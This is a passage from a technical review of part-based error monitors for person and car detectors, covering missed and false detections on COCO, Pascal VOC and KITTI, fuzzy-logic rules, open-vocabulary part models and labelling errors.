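| COCO | Cascade R-CNN | 224 − 346 = −122 | 105 − 93 = 12 | 10 − 22 = −12 |
| Pascal VOC | FCOS | 70 − 137 = −67 | 71 − 21 = 50 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Pascal VOC | YOLOX | 14 − 38 = −24 | 22 − 38 = −16 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Pascal VOC | Cascade R-CNN | 50 − 82 = −32 | 22 − 20 = 2 | 6 − 13 = −7 |

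Even the best result, 171 with FCOS on COCO, is small next to the 1,579 false detections in that test. The separate part detector found at least one part in all but 7% to 20% of the false detections. Many of the detections where it found a part were probably badly placed boxes around real people. Others may have been correct boxes around unlabelled people, which a part check should not flag. The person detectors produced 968 to 1,579 false detections on COCO, compared with about 14,000 to 15,500 correct ones, so a modest share of missing labels would account for many of the apparent mistakes.

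The per-image results are similarly weak. With a separate part detector, alarm recall for false detections ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 and the MCC from 0.17 to 0.36. Schwaiger and colleagues conclude that the monitors are "less suited" to this task.

In all six tests, the second person detector flagged more correct detections than false ones as doubtful. This result doesn't hold for every pair of person detectors. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* describes a system that also drops detections a second detector fails to confirm, and reports far fewer false detections with no loss of correct ones. That system combines two quite different detectors, which may explain part of the difference in results.

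Parts can also help with false detections if a program considers several of them together. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) describes a search for bio-digesters, facilities that turn organic waste into gas. The detectors for tanks and piles make many errors, so the program estimates how probable the number of tanks and piles inside a candidate site would be for a real bio-digester. The 2023 rule is much cruder, since it needs only a single hand to confirm a person.

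### What joint training changed

With joint training, the network made fewer false detections to begin with. The number of images with at least one false detection fell by 25% to 50%, for example from 799 to 432 with YOLOX on COCO. The total number of false detections fell by 23% to 52%.

A stricter confidence threshold could also have reduced false detections, but it would tend to reduce correct detections too. With FCOS on COCO, correct detections rose from 13,773 to 14,275 while false detections fell from 1,579 to 1,118. YOLOX gained 33 correct detections on COCO and lost 452 false ones. With Cascade R-CNN, false detections fell from 1,249 to 691, but correct detections also fell, from 14,177 to 13,847. Some of the reduction in false detections with Cascade R-CNN may therefore come from a stricter confidence threshold, which the authors chose separately for each network.

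The monitor caught almost none of the remaining false detections, because the joint detectors found a part in 96% to 99% of them. A network that mistakes a coat rack for a person may also mistake the top of it for a head, though badly placed boxes and missing labels would have the same effect. With YOLOX on COCO, the monitor flagged 8 of the 516 remaining false detections, along with 16 correct ones. Joint training thus improves the person detector and helps the monitor catch missed people, but the monitor can then catch almost no false detections.

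In their conclusion, Schwaiger and colleagues ask why joint training helps but leave the question open. Learning where heads and legs are may teach the network how a body is built. Or any additional classes might help, even ones unrelated to people, by making the network learn finer distinctions. One test, which they did not run, would be to train the same detector on people and eight unrelated classes, such as chairs and bicycles, with a similar number of boxes. If false detections fell by as much as with body parts, the structure of the body would not be the reason.

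### How far the results carry over

The person detectors were weak by current standards. Schwaiger and colleagues report the detectors' average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (AP50), which summarizes detection quality over all confidence thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. The detectors scored 97 to 99 on DensePose images, but only 27 to 43 on COCO and 57 to 69 on Pascal VOC. They were trained on 13,483 images, while COCO's 2017 training data contains 64,115 images with people.

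The COCO scores probably exaggerate the problem. About 90% of the boxes FCOS reported at its chosen threshold were correct. With such precision, an AP50 of 27 would mean it found at most about 30% of the people, yet it missed nobody in two thirds of the test images. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the AP50 also covers small people, whom the monitor test excluded. The paper doesn't specify whether it does.

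The effect of a better person detector is hard to predict. It would miss fewer people, but those it still missed would probably be harder cases, with fewer visible parts. There is a hint of this in the results for YOLOX, which had the highest AP50 everywhere, while its monitors had the lowest alarm recall for missed people among the part-based set-ups on both datasets. But a modern part detector would also be better, which would tend to raise alarm recall, and three architectures are too few to separate the two effects.

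The test excluded people smaller than 2,247 square pixels, which left out most distant pedestrians, whose hands and feet may be only a few pixels wide. All the COCO test images contain people, so the results don't measure how often a falsely detected body part would raise an alarm when the track is empty.

Schwaiger and colleagues chose the overlap thresholds with the best MCC but don't mention a separate set of images for choosing them. If they used the test images, the results are probably only slightly too good, since there are only two numbers to adjust and thousands of images. The settings also seem to have differed between the two tests. In the per-image test with FCOS on COCO, the second person detector caused 751 false alarms on images without a false detection. Each of these false alarms requires at least one correct box that the monitor flagged, but the per-object test counts only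 447 such boxes.

A more practical problem is that results are given for only one operating point per set-up. The MCC gives equal status to images with and without errors, and there is no reason to think a train operator would weigh them equally. Lower confidence thresholds for the part detector would catch more missed people but also produce more ghost parts. Without results for several thresholds, nobody can tell whether the joint detector could have reached an alarm recall of, say, 80%, or how many false alarms it would then have raised. The alarm precision was also measured on test sets in which about three images in ten contain a miss, and it would be lower with a detector that makes fewer errors.

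### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repetition of this experiment with newer detectors. The closest follow-up, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026), comes from the same institute and shares two authors with the 2023 paper. It describes the development of a system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The system's detectors missed 1,897 of 7,532 people (25%) on a deliberately difficult test set of 2,520 frames, with people who were partly hidden, bending down or completely covered.

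Kurzidem and colleagues mention the part-based monitor and pose estimation as possible ways to handle people hidden behind objects. For their first version, they instead chose three ceiling cameras with different views, and added conventional motion detection, which needs no machine learning, for people in unusual poses. They give no results for a part-based monitor in this setting, so their choice is weak evidence about how well one would have worked.

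Fraunhofer IKS still promotes the idea on its web page *Person and Object Detection*, which lists body-part detection as one of several methods in its "Safety Net", next to depth and motion analysis and multiple cameras. Its undated leaflet, *Dependable Person Detection*, advertises the monitor as able to detect people "even in cases of strong occlusions". Neither gives measurements, and the 2023 experiment didn't break down its results by how much of a person was hidden.

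Other researchers have since built monitors that detect missed objects without using parts. *LFA* (2026) describes one for automated driving that learns from activity in the detector's internal layers. During training, a frame counts as an error if any annotated object lacks a matching detection, which is nearly the definition used in the 2023 per-image test.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) combines such internal activity, taken from the 2023 detector YOLOv8l, with the output of DINO, a general image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. One network condenses the detector's activity into a list of 64 numbers, and another does the same for DINO's output. Training brings the two lists close together for images in which the detector found everyone and moves them apart for images in which it missed a person. In operation, the monitor rejects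 an image if the lists differ too much.

On 2,693 COCO images, YOLOv8l found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8l found 84.5%. The monitor's setting was meant to reject 5% of the images without a missed person. The part-based monitors of 2023 had a similar false alarm rate on COCO, rejecting about 3% to 6% of such images. The other results can't be compared directly, because the detectors and images differ and Schwaiger and colleagues don't report the share of people their detectors found in images without an alarm.

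The gain was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of images. On pictures in rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The average over six unusual domains, mostly artistic ones such as cartoons and paintings, rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new domains as well, which contradicts these results. The method also needs training examples of the particular detector's misses, and running DINO on every image adds a lot of computation. Unlike an unmatched head, the alarm doesn't show where in the image the missed person is, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave locating the failure to future work.

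## Part evidence without a trained part detector

Schwaiger and colleagues could train part detectors because annotators had already outlined body parts in thousands of COCO photographs. Few other kinds of object have part labels. Among the older datasets, Cityscapes Panoptic Parts covers 5 kinds of object, Pascal-Part 20 and PACO 75. Developers who want a part check for anything else must pay for new labels or find other evidence of parts.

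### What part labels cost

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides part labels for all 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. Labels for 90 kinds already existed. For the other 910, fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 91,000 photographs, which is a little over five minutes per photograph and roughly 70 to 80 seconds per part. *What's the Point* (2015) reports a similar time, 79 seconds, for outlining one whole object in COCO, so outlining a part takes about as long as outlining an object, and most objects have several parts. The overlap rule needs only boxes, which are quicker to draw, so labelling for a part detector should take less time than this.

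Annotators also have to agree on what the parts are and where they end. *PartImageNet* (2021), which describes an earlier dataset, gives the border between head and body as an example of one that no written rule can define for every pose. For the newer dataset, the developers took lists of parts from the public database Wikidata where they could (a hammer has a handle, a striker and a hammerhead) and otherwise asked volunteers. One annotator labeled all 100 photographs of a given kind of object to keep the borders consistent. Inspectors checked ten of the 100 and sent the whole set back if two were bad.

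### Reading parts from the detector's own layers

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) avoid training a part detector by using what a person detector has already learned. Each inner layer of the detector turns the image into a coarse grid with a list of numbers at each point. If the detector has learned anything about legs, some combination of these numbers should be high where there is a leg.

A concept model finds that combination. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds the results and a learned constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The weights are the same at every grid point, which makes the concept model a 1×1 convolution. For a layer with 256 numbers per point, it has only 257 values to learn. The output is a map of leg scores across the image. The concept model leaves the detector unchanged, whereas a concept bottleneck classifier has to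 base its decision on such named concepts.

The method still needs some part labels, but labels that take little effort to make are enough. COCO contains keypoints, single points that mark people's joints and eyes. Schwalbe and colleagues drew a filled circle around each eye, wrist and ankle, and connected the joints of arms and legs with thick lines. The width of the circles and lines was 5% of the person's height. They used these shapes instead of real outlines to train models for five concepts (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle) on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third the size of Mask R-CNN.

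The resulting part maps are rough. With the best threshold, the eye pixels that the Mask R-CNN concept model found had an IoU of 0.44 with the drawn circles over the whole test set. The IoU for wrists was 0.18, and EfficientDet's concept models were worse on all five parts. Some of this error comes from the drawings, which show arms as lines of constant width although real arms vary in width.

### A rule with degrees of truth

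The monitor tests the rule that a body part implies a person nearby. In ordinary logic, a pixel breaks this rule if it has a body part but no person, and satisfies it otherwise. But the networks produce scores, not yes-or-no answers. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to every score would treat a leg score of 0.49 the same as a score of 0.

Fuzzy logic works with the scores directly by treating them as degrees of truth. Let a be the score for a body part at a pixel and b the score for a person there, which comes from the detector's person boxes. "a implies b" means "not a, or b". In the variant called product logic, "not a" is 1 − a, and "x or y" is x + y − xy. Inserting 1 − a for x and b for y gives

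truth of the rule = (1 − a) + b − (1 − a) × b = 1 − a + a × b

The alarm score is a × (1 − b), the amount by which the rule falls short of full truth. It is high only if the body-part score, a, is high and the person score, b, is low.

A pixel on the shin of a person the detector has missed might have a leg score of 0.9 and a person score of 0.2. The rule's truth value is then 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the alarm score is 0.72. If the detector had found the person with a score of 0.95, the truth value would be 0.955 and the alarm score 0.045. With a weaker leg score of 0.45 and a person score of 0.05, the alarm score is still 0.43, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded the leg.

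Fuzzy logic also offers another definition of "implies", the residuated implication, which in product logic divides b by a whenever a is larger. Schwalbe and colleagues found it far too sensitive. On an empty patch of road with a body-part score of 0.02 and a person score of 0.005, it gives a truth value of only 0.25, while the formula above gives 0.98, even though both scores are low enough to indicate that nothing is there.

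"Nearby" meant the same pixel in the main experiments. A version that also accepted a match a few pixels away was clearly better at finding individual missed pixels but needed a lot of memory.

Degrees of truth make sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the pixels with a leg score of 0.7 belong to legs. To counter overconfidence, Schwalbe and colleagues used a Laplace approximation. It replaces the single best set of weights with a bell-shaped spread of plausible ones, and averaging over them pulls poorly supported scores away from 0 and 1. This adds little computation because a concept model has so few weights, but it improved the results only slightly.

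The program averages the alarm scores within each window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the size of a head in the test images, and raises an alarm for the whole image if the highest average exceeds a threshold. Averaging keeps a few stray pixels from triggering the alarm.

The test applied the same window to the annotations. An image counted as faulty if at least half the pixels in any window belonged to a person but were not covered by the detector. This is stricter than the 2023 definition. A box that falls 17 pixels short on one side of a large person can make an image faulty, even if the box's IoU with the correct one is above 0.9.

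### Comparison with an alarm that always sounds

The monitor's pixel-level area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen missed pixel gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing would give 0.5. Many of the other pixels are easy to rule out, though, because they show sky or walls, where nothing resembles a limb.

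For whole images, the AUC was much lower, at 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet. The separate FCOS part detector of 2023 raised an alarm on 44% of the COCO images with a missed person and on about 6% of the others. That single setting already implies an AUC of about 0.69. The results are only roughly comparable because the two experiments define errors differently and the later one left out small people.

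Schwalbe and colleagues also report F-scores, which combine alarm precision P and alarm recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, F10 strongly favours recall, and F0.1 strongly favours precision. The paper reports each score at the alarm threshold that maximises it on the test images, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. The F10 scores look impressive, at 0.975 for Mask R-CNN and 0.993 for EfficientDet.

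But an alarm that sounds on every image also does well on F10. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of images that are faulty, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p) and its F10 is 101p / (100p + 1). Schwalbe and colleagues state that 27.7% of the test images were faulty, which gives an F1 of 0.434 and an F10 of 0.975.

The paper doesn't give a separate share of faulty images for EfficientDet, but it can be inferred. A monitor with its threshold at zero flags every image, so the best F10 can't be lower than the F10 from flagging everything. If the two are equal, an F10 of 0.993 implies that about 58% of the images were faulty. The same calculation for Mask R-CNN gives 27.9%, almost exactly the stated figure, so the method seems sound. EfficientDet's share may be so high partly because the program enlarged its images to 640 pixels, compared with 400 for Mask R-CNN. A window of fixed size then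 covers less of the scene, so smaller misses count.

| Measure | Mask R-CNN: monitor at best | Mask R-CNN: constant alarm | EfficientDet: monitor at best | EfficientDet: constant alarm (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F10 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| F1 | 0.466 | 0.434 | 0.755 | about 0.74 |
| F0.1 | 0.492 | 0.279 | 0.899 | about 0.59 |

The monitor adds no measurable benefit when recall matters most, and very little when recall and precision count equally. Schwalbe and colleagues describe a recall of at least 0.98 with a precision of at least 0.60 as an acceptable balance for EfficientDet, but an alarm that always sounds would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.58.

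A monitor that always raises an alarm can still get a substantial F1 score, so a small F1 gain over it doesn't show that a monitor is useless. The 2023 FCOS part detector had an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a constant alarm, but its MCC was 0.45, compared with 0 for a constant alarm.

The clear gain is in F0.1. With a high threshold, the EfficientDet monitor reached a precision of at least 0.95 at a recall of 0.1. If 2,900 of COCO's 5,000 validation images were faulty, it would raise about 290 correct alarms and 15 false ones, and miss the other 2,600 faulty images. It would catch far too few errors for a safety monitor, but its alarms would be useful for choosing images for retraining, especially as the search needs no annotations of people.

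Fuzzy logic helped mainly when nobody tuned the threshold. At the default of 0.5, F1 for Mask R-CNN was about 0.15 with yes-or-no logic and between 0.24 and 0.30 with fuzzy logic, which is still below the F1 of the constant alarm. With tuned thresholds, the difference almost disappeared.

### The rule in reverse

To find false detections, Schwalbe and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part. The program checks each predicted person box for a pixel with a high body-part score. They counted a box as false only if annotated people covered less than 20% of it, which was true of 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's.

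The AUC for detecting Mask R-CNN's false boxes was 0.93, far higher than for missed people. The best F1 was only 0.25, so the alarms' precision and recall can't both be above 25%. However, false boxes were so rare that an alarm on every box would have an F1 of 0.03. The method also did poorly on very small boxes.

This result is better than that of the 2023 part detectors on false detections, probably in large part because the definition of a false detection differs. In 2023, a badly placed box around a real person counted as false, and such a box usually contains a limb. The 20% coverage limit excludes most of these boxes and leaves boxes around things that aren't people, which the rule is better suited to finding.

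In some of the images that broke the first rule most severely, Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people when an object in front of them or their own limbs divided their visible body into separate pieces. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. In other images, the concept models caused the violation by responding to the limbs of animals and puppets.

Schwalbe and colleagues warn that a broken rule doesn't always mean a detection error, and that rules about anatomy can reflect human bias. A monitor that assumes a typical body may protect people with other bodies less well. The concept models also cannot be better than the features they use, so anything that degrades those features affects both the detector and the monitor.

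### Asking for parts in words

Some newer models need no part labels from the user. An open-vocabulary detector takes a text prompt, such as "left hand" or "wheel", and returns boxes around whatever matches it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object. Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, can answer longer requests with coordinates.

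SAM 3 has a feature that could reduce ghost parts. It estimates the chance that the phrase applies to anything in the image, then multiplies every candidate's score by that estimate. If "leg" has a 0.3 chance of being present and a table leg scores 0.9, the final score is 0.27, well below the 0.5 threshold that Carion and colleagues use in their tests. This helps on an empty track but does little in an image with one clearly visible person, because "leg" is then certainly present and a table leg beside them keeps nearly its full score.

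All these models are much better at whole objects than at parts. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives the mean IoU, in percent, between the region each model returned and the annotated one. Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, and SAM 3 turned its boxes into outlines. VisionReasoner is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters.

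| Model | Parts in Pascal-Part | Parts in PartImageNet | Whole objects in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with SAM 3 | 13.1 | 31.4 | 79.3 |
| VisionReasoner | 27.4 | 45.6 | 86.7 |
| SAM 3 with a text prompt | 33.1 | 53.9 | 85.3 |
| Model of Mehrab and colleagues | 38.6 | 56.9 | 87.5 |

The last model did have some part training, on 1,200 images. Before that training, the network scored 12.8 and 21.9 on parts and only 36.9 on whole objects. It handles whole objects well in other tests, so much of the gain may come from learning the required answer format. More part images alone do not explain the gain, because VisionReasoner, retrained on the same images with its original method, improved by only 3 points on a third set of parts and still scored 13 points below the new model.

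A detector with these low scores could still support a useful monitor. A head box twice as large as it should be has a poor IoU but still lies mostly inside the person, which is all the overlap rule requires. The averages also include small parts that no monitor would need, such as a cat's nose. However, the queries appear to name only parts that are in the image, so the scores are little guide to how the detector handles ghost parts.

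Mehrab and colleagues describe a typical mistake of vision-language models, which are likely to return the whole mug when prompted for its handle. A consistency check can still raise a correct alarm despite this mistake, for example if the model responds to "leg" by outlining an entire person whom the detector missed. But the monitor then works like a second person detector, and in 2023 a second person detector found far fewer missed people than a part detector did.

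The order in which a model searches matters more. Mehrab and colleagues' model first locates the whole object, then looks for the part inside it. *LangHOPS* (Miao, Zaech and colleagues, 2025) works similarly, using a language model to help divide each object it has already outlined into parts. If such a system misses a person, it has no region in which to search for that person's head. Its parts can therefore reveal few missed people beyond those its own whole-object search would find. A search for unmatched parts needs a model that finds heads directly.

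LangHOPS also shows that part detection transfers poorly to new data. Trained on Pascal-Part and several other datasets, then tested on PartImageNet, it reached an average precision of 62.8 for objects and 16.4 for parts. When trained on PartImageNet itself, it reached 83.9 and 49.2. Some of the drop occurs because the datasets divide objects into parts differently. Pascal-Part separates a cat's eyes, nose and ears, while PartImageNet has only head, body, foot and tail. Such differences don't matter for a monitor as long as the system finds some part of the animal.

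### Wording and speed

The accuracy of a text-prompted model can depend on the wording of the prompt, so the wording needs testing. Thakur and Singhal (2026) measured this effect in *LexiDet-OVD* by giving four open-vocabulary detectors several names for the same object, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles". On COCO images, the average gap between the best and worst wording was 23.4 points of AP50 for Grounding DINO and 19.8 for OWL-ViT, but only 6.6 for YOLO-World-v2 and 5.3 for OWLv2, so high sensitivity to wording isn't inevitable.

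In one of Thakur and Singhal's examples, OWL-ViT placed the same box around a person at a food truck for the prompts "person" and "human", but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, changing the prompt from "person" to "human" would have made the detector miss the person. Thakur and Singhal tested only whole objects, but parts can be named in at least as many ways ("lower leg", "shin", "calf").

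One remedy is to run several wordings and combine the results. One version, Prompt Consensus, rescores each box by averaging its mean confidence and the share of wordings that produced it. If two of four wordings produce a box with a mean confidence of 0.3, its new score is (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4. Such combinations helped in several cases, but none was best for all models and datasets. They also multiply the number of prompts.

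SAM 3 accepts one phrase at a time and takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre chip. Checking the eight body parts used in 2023 would therefore take at most 240 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.3 metres. The real figure should be lower, since the program can analyse the image once and reuse the result for each phrase. But the model has about 850 million parameters and would run more slowly on a vehicle's computer. The vision-language models in the comparison by Mehrab and colleagues took about 2 to 3 seconds, in which the car would travel 26 to 40 metres. Miao and colleagues also name the computation required as an obstacle to using their system in real time.

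A slow model could still be used before deployment to label parts for training a small, fast detector. Carion and colleagues got encouraging results with whole objects. They withheld all food and drink images from SAM 3's training, then used the model and automatic checkers to label such images. Training on these labels eventually worked about as well as training on labels made with human help. Training on labels made without the checkers worked much less well. The starting labels would be worse for parts. Li and colleagues show examples in which two earlier general models, VLPart and SAM, failed to divide objects into correctly named parts.

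### General models as monitors

Those automatic checkers are close to a monitor. Carion and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Llama 3.2, for two tasks. In the first, it receives an image, a phrase and a proposed outline, and checks whether the outline is good and fits the phrase. In the second, it checks whether the outlines cover *every* object that fits the phrase. The first task is effectively a check for false detections and the second a check for missed objects, and neither uses parts.

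The checkers raised SAM 3's score from 54.0 to 62.3, on a scale where humans scored 72.8. Replacing SAM 3's estimate of whether the phrase applies with the checker for missed objects brought the score to 61.2, and removing bad outlines added the other 1.1 points. On new kinds of image, the checker for false detections worked well without further training, but the one for missed objects needed some more human labels. Carion and colleagues used both to prepare data, where a delay of seconds does no harm.

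Zimmermann and colleagues also use a general model, DINO, but without text or parts. Their monitor raised the share of people found from 64.3% to 84.5%, and comparisons with other monitors show how much DINO contributes to this gain. Three monitors based on unusual activity inside the detector reached only about 65%, and one based on DINO's output alone reached 69.1%. They contrast their approach with an earlier monitor, DECIDER, which compares images with written descriptions of a class's attributes. Part names would be a natural choice for such descriptions.

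If a general model is available, a monitor could simply prompt it for "person" instead of for parts. Unlike the second person detector of 2023, SAM 3 differs from an ordinary person detector in design and training images, so the two may have fewer misses in common. SAM 3 also copes well with unusual images. Its average precision for whole objects was 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O, the collection of cartoons, paintings and bad-weather scenes on which YOLOv8l found far fewer people. However, *TAG* (2026) reports that when SAM 3 is applied to new tasks without adaptation, it often misses visible objects or mislabels them, even though it outlines shapes well. A part prompt might catch some of the people that the prompt "person" misses. Running one model with both kinds of prompt on the same missed people would show whether it does, but the works above don't include that test.

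## Checking a detected object for its expected parts

A part check can also examine each object the detector reports and test whether its box contains the expected parts, instead of searching the whole image for heads and legs. This check is meant to find false detections. It can't reveal missed objects, because they have no box to examine. When the part detectors of 2023 were used to find false detections, they flagged barely more errors than correct boxes.

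*Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes such a monitor for automated driving, where a false detection can make a car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision.

### From a box to an alarm

For each person or car that the detector reports, the program goes through four steps:

1. It cuts the box out of the image and resizes the crop to a standard size.
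2. A filter turns the crop into a single-channel picture of its edges, which removes the colour.
3. A small network scores ten parts, five for a person (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five for a car (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate). A second network chooses a class from these scores alone.
4. The program compares this class with the detector's and raises an alarm if they differ.

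The two networks in step 3 form a concept bottleneck model, a design from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The first network, g, turns an image x into scores for concepts that people chose in advance. The second, f, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)). An engineer can therefore trace a wrong answer to a wrong concept score, or change a score by hand and see how the answer changes.

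If the detector reports a person where there is only a shadow, the scores for head, arm, torso, leg and hand should all be near 0. The second network should then reject "person", which triggers the alarm. Training determines how much each part counts, so a hand alone may not be enough to support the detection, whereas any single part is enough under the overlap rule. The scores indicate whether a part is in the crop, but not where.

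There are several ways to train the two components. In independent training, g learns to predict the parts and f learns to predict the class from the true part labels. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

L_class(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_parts(g(x), c)

where y is the true class, c stands for the true part labels, each L measures the size of the errors, and λ sets the weight of the part labels. Keser and colleagues chose joint training because it had performed best in the original work. It has a side effect that matters later: an error in the class also changes how g scores the parts.

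The model was trained on Broden, a collection of images with part labels. The monitor needs only the detector's boxes and classes, so in principle the same monitor can check any detector.

### Accuracy with and without colour

The edge filter comes from a physical model of how materials reflect light, and its output should change little when the lighting changes. One value, trained with the rest of the network, controls how much the filter smooths the image. Smoothing reduces noise but also removes detail.

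Keser and colleagues tested the classifier on Broden images with and without the filter, then repeated the test on versions artificially corrupted at severity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications.

| Test images | Person, with colour | Person, colour removed | Car, with colour | Car, colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
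| Brightness | 33.9 | 85.7 | 64.9 | 88.8 |
| Contrast | 33.0 | 85.6 | 52.2 | 87.5 |
| Fog | 34.6 | 84.7 | 69.4 | 87.3 |
| Frost | 34.9 | 74.8 | 69.5 | 80.1 |
| Blur | 35.2 | 75.2 | 70.0 | 81.7 |
| Compression | 35.1 | 83.8 | 69.7 | 87.6 |
| Saturation | 34.9 | 85.7 | 68.9 | 89.3 |
| Shot noise | 34.3 | 65.5 | 42.1 | 74.6 |
| Snow | 35.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 77.9 |

Removing colour lowers scores by one or two points on clean images but helps a great deal on corrupted ones. Noise and snow remain the hardest corruptions for people, probably because they add edges.

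The results with colour are odd, though, because fog and image compression affect a picture very differently, yet accuracy for people is between 33% and 35.3% under all nine corruptions. The network may have given nearly the same answer for every corrupted image, perhaps because of a general shift in the input values. If so, a better-prepared colour network would narrow the gap. The test also measures only how well the model classifies crops, not how well its alarms find a detector's errors.

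### Invented objects and missing labels on COCO

Keser and colleagues applied the monitor, without retraining it, to YOLOv5 detections on COCO. They counted a detection as hallucinated if it didn't overlap with any annotated object of the same class. The monitor flagged 4% of about 3,000 hallucinated people and 12% of hallucinated cars. Alarm precision was 0.20 to 0.23 for people and 0.26 to 0.35 for cars. For people, that is roughly 120 correct alarms and at most 480 false ones. The F1 score for people is about 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the reverse fuzzy rule, which was tested with a different detector and a slightly looser definition of hallucination.

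Keser and colleagues then inspected more than 50 objects that had been counted as hallucinations but that the monitor had not flagged. Most had been miscounted because labels were missing, inaccurate or inconsistent, even in a supposedly improved set of COCO labels. The detector was often right about these objects, and the monitor was often right not to flag them.

The true alarm recall is therefore probably higher than 4%. If 80% of the 3,000 people were real, only 600 would be false detections, and 120 correct alarms would mean a recall of 20%. But better labels would not improve the precision, because the false alarms are by definition on boxes that overlap with an annotated person, and adding more annotations would not change that. Some of the 120 "correct" alarms may also be on unlabelled people whose parts the monitor failed to recognise, since the inspection covered only boxes without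 an alarm.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* re-annotated COCO's 5,000 validation images, which had 36,781 labels, and found another 16,219 objects that were unlabeled. Many of these are small or ambiguous. Only 2,685 of the 16,219 are at least 40 pixels high and have a class on which annotators largely agreed.

The same work also examined apparent false detections by Grounding DINO, ranked by the detector's confidence. At the best cutoff on COCO, 38% of them pointed to a labelling error, such as a missing or badly placed box. On KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, the figure was 57%. Without a cutoff, it was only about 2% on both. The more confident an apparently false detection is, the more likely the label is wrong. This makes it harder to test a monitor, because a deployed system acts on confident detections. Keser and colleagues suggest also using their monitor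 to find labelling errors, by having an annotator look again when the detector and the monitor agree on an object that has no label.

### What a crop leaves out

Hallucinated objects are only some of the false detections. The rest are badly placed boxes, which are harder to recognise from a crop.

Suppose a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 300 high, and the detector's box covers only the top 140 pixels. If the whole person is visible, the IoU is 140/300, or 0.47, and the box counts as false. If a wall hides everything below the waist, COCO or KITTI annotators would draw their box around only the visible part, and the same detection would have an IoU of 1. The crop is identical in both cases, with a head, a torso and arms but no legs. The cases differ only just below the box, where there is either a wall or a pair of legs.

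Objects that appear in two pieces because something blocks the middle, such as a car behind a tree, add to the problem. Keser and colleagues found that annotators sometimes drew a separate box around each piece and sometimes drew one box around both.

They suggest adding a small margin around each box to give the classifier some of the surroundings. A part detector that searches the whole image already has this information. It can report the legs as unmatched parts if they are visible below the box, which is one reason to combine the two kinds of check.

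### Fine-tuning on a detector's own errors

Keser and colleagues also tried to train the monitor to recognise false boxes. They ran another detector, SqueezeDet, on about 3,731 KITTI images, labelled each of its boxes as false or not, and continued training the monitor on the cropped boxes. They then tested it on the other half of the dataset, at KITTI's "easy" level, which covers large, fully visible objects.

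| Class | IoU needed for a correct box | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.83 / 0.01 | 0.72 / 0.95 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.96 / 0.07 | 0.81 / 0.56 |

For every 100 false pedestrian boxes, the fine-tuned monitor flagged 95, and it also flagged about 37 correct boxes. For every 100 false car boxes, it flagged 56, plus about 13 correct ones. False car boxes may be harder to detect because the IoU threshold for cars is stricter, so a box that is slightly too large counts as false.

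These results look far better than those on COCO, but Keser and colleagues don't report what share of the boxes were false, so we can't compare the monitor with one that raises an alarm on every box. If 70% of SqueezeDet's pedestrian boxes were false, the fine-tuned monitor would be little better than that. The share may well have been high, because 96% of the car alarms on KITTI were correct before fine-tuning, compared with 63% on COCO at the same IoU threshold. A larger share of false boxes on KITTI would explain the difference.

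Labelling errors are a further concern. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had many annotators recheck the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 original labels. They found 206 pedestrians whom the original annotators had overlooked or marked with a poor box. This count includes only people at least 25 pixels high on whom the new annotators largely agreed, and excludes regions that KITTI marks as containing unlabelled objects. By this count, just over 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. A monitor trained on such labels may learn to reject the kinds of pedestrian that KITTI's annotators tended to overlook. A test set with the same gaps would count these rejections as correct, but on the road each one would wrongly flag the detection of a real person.

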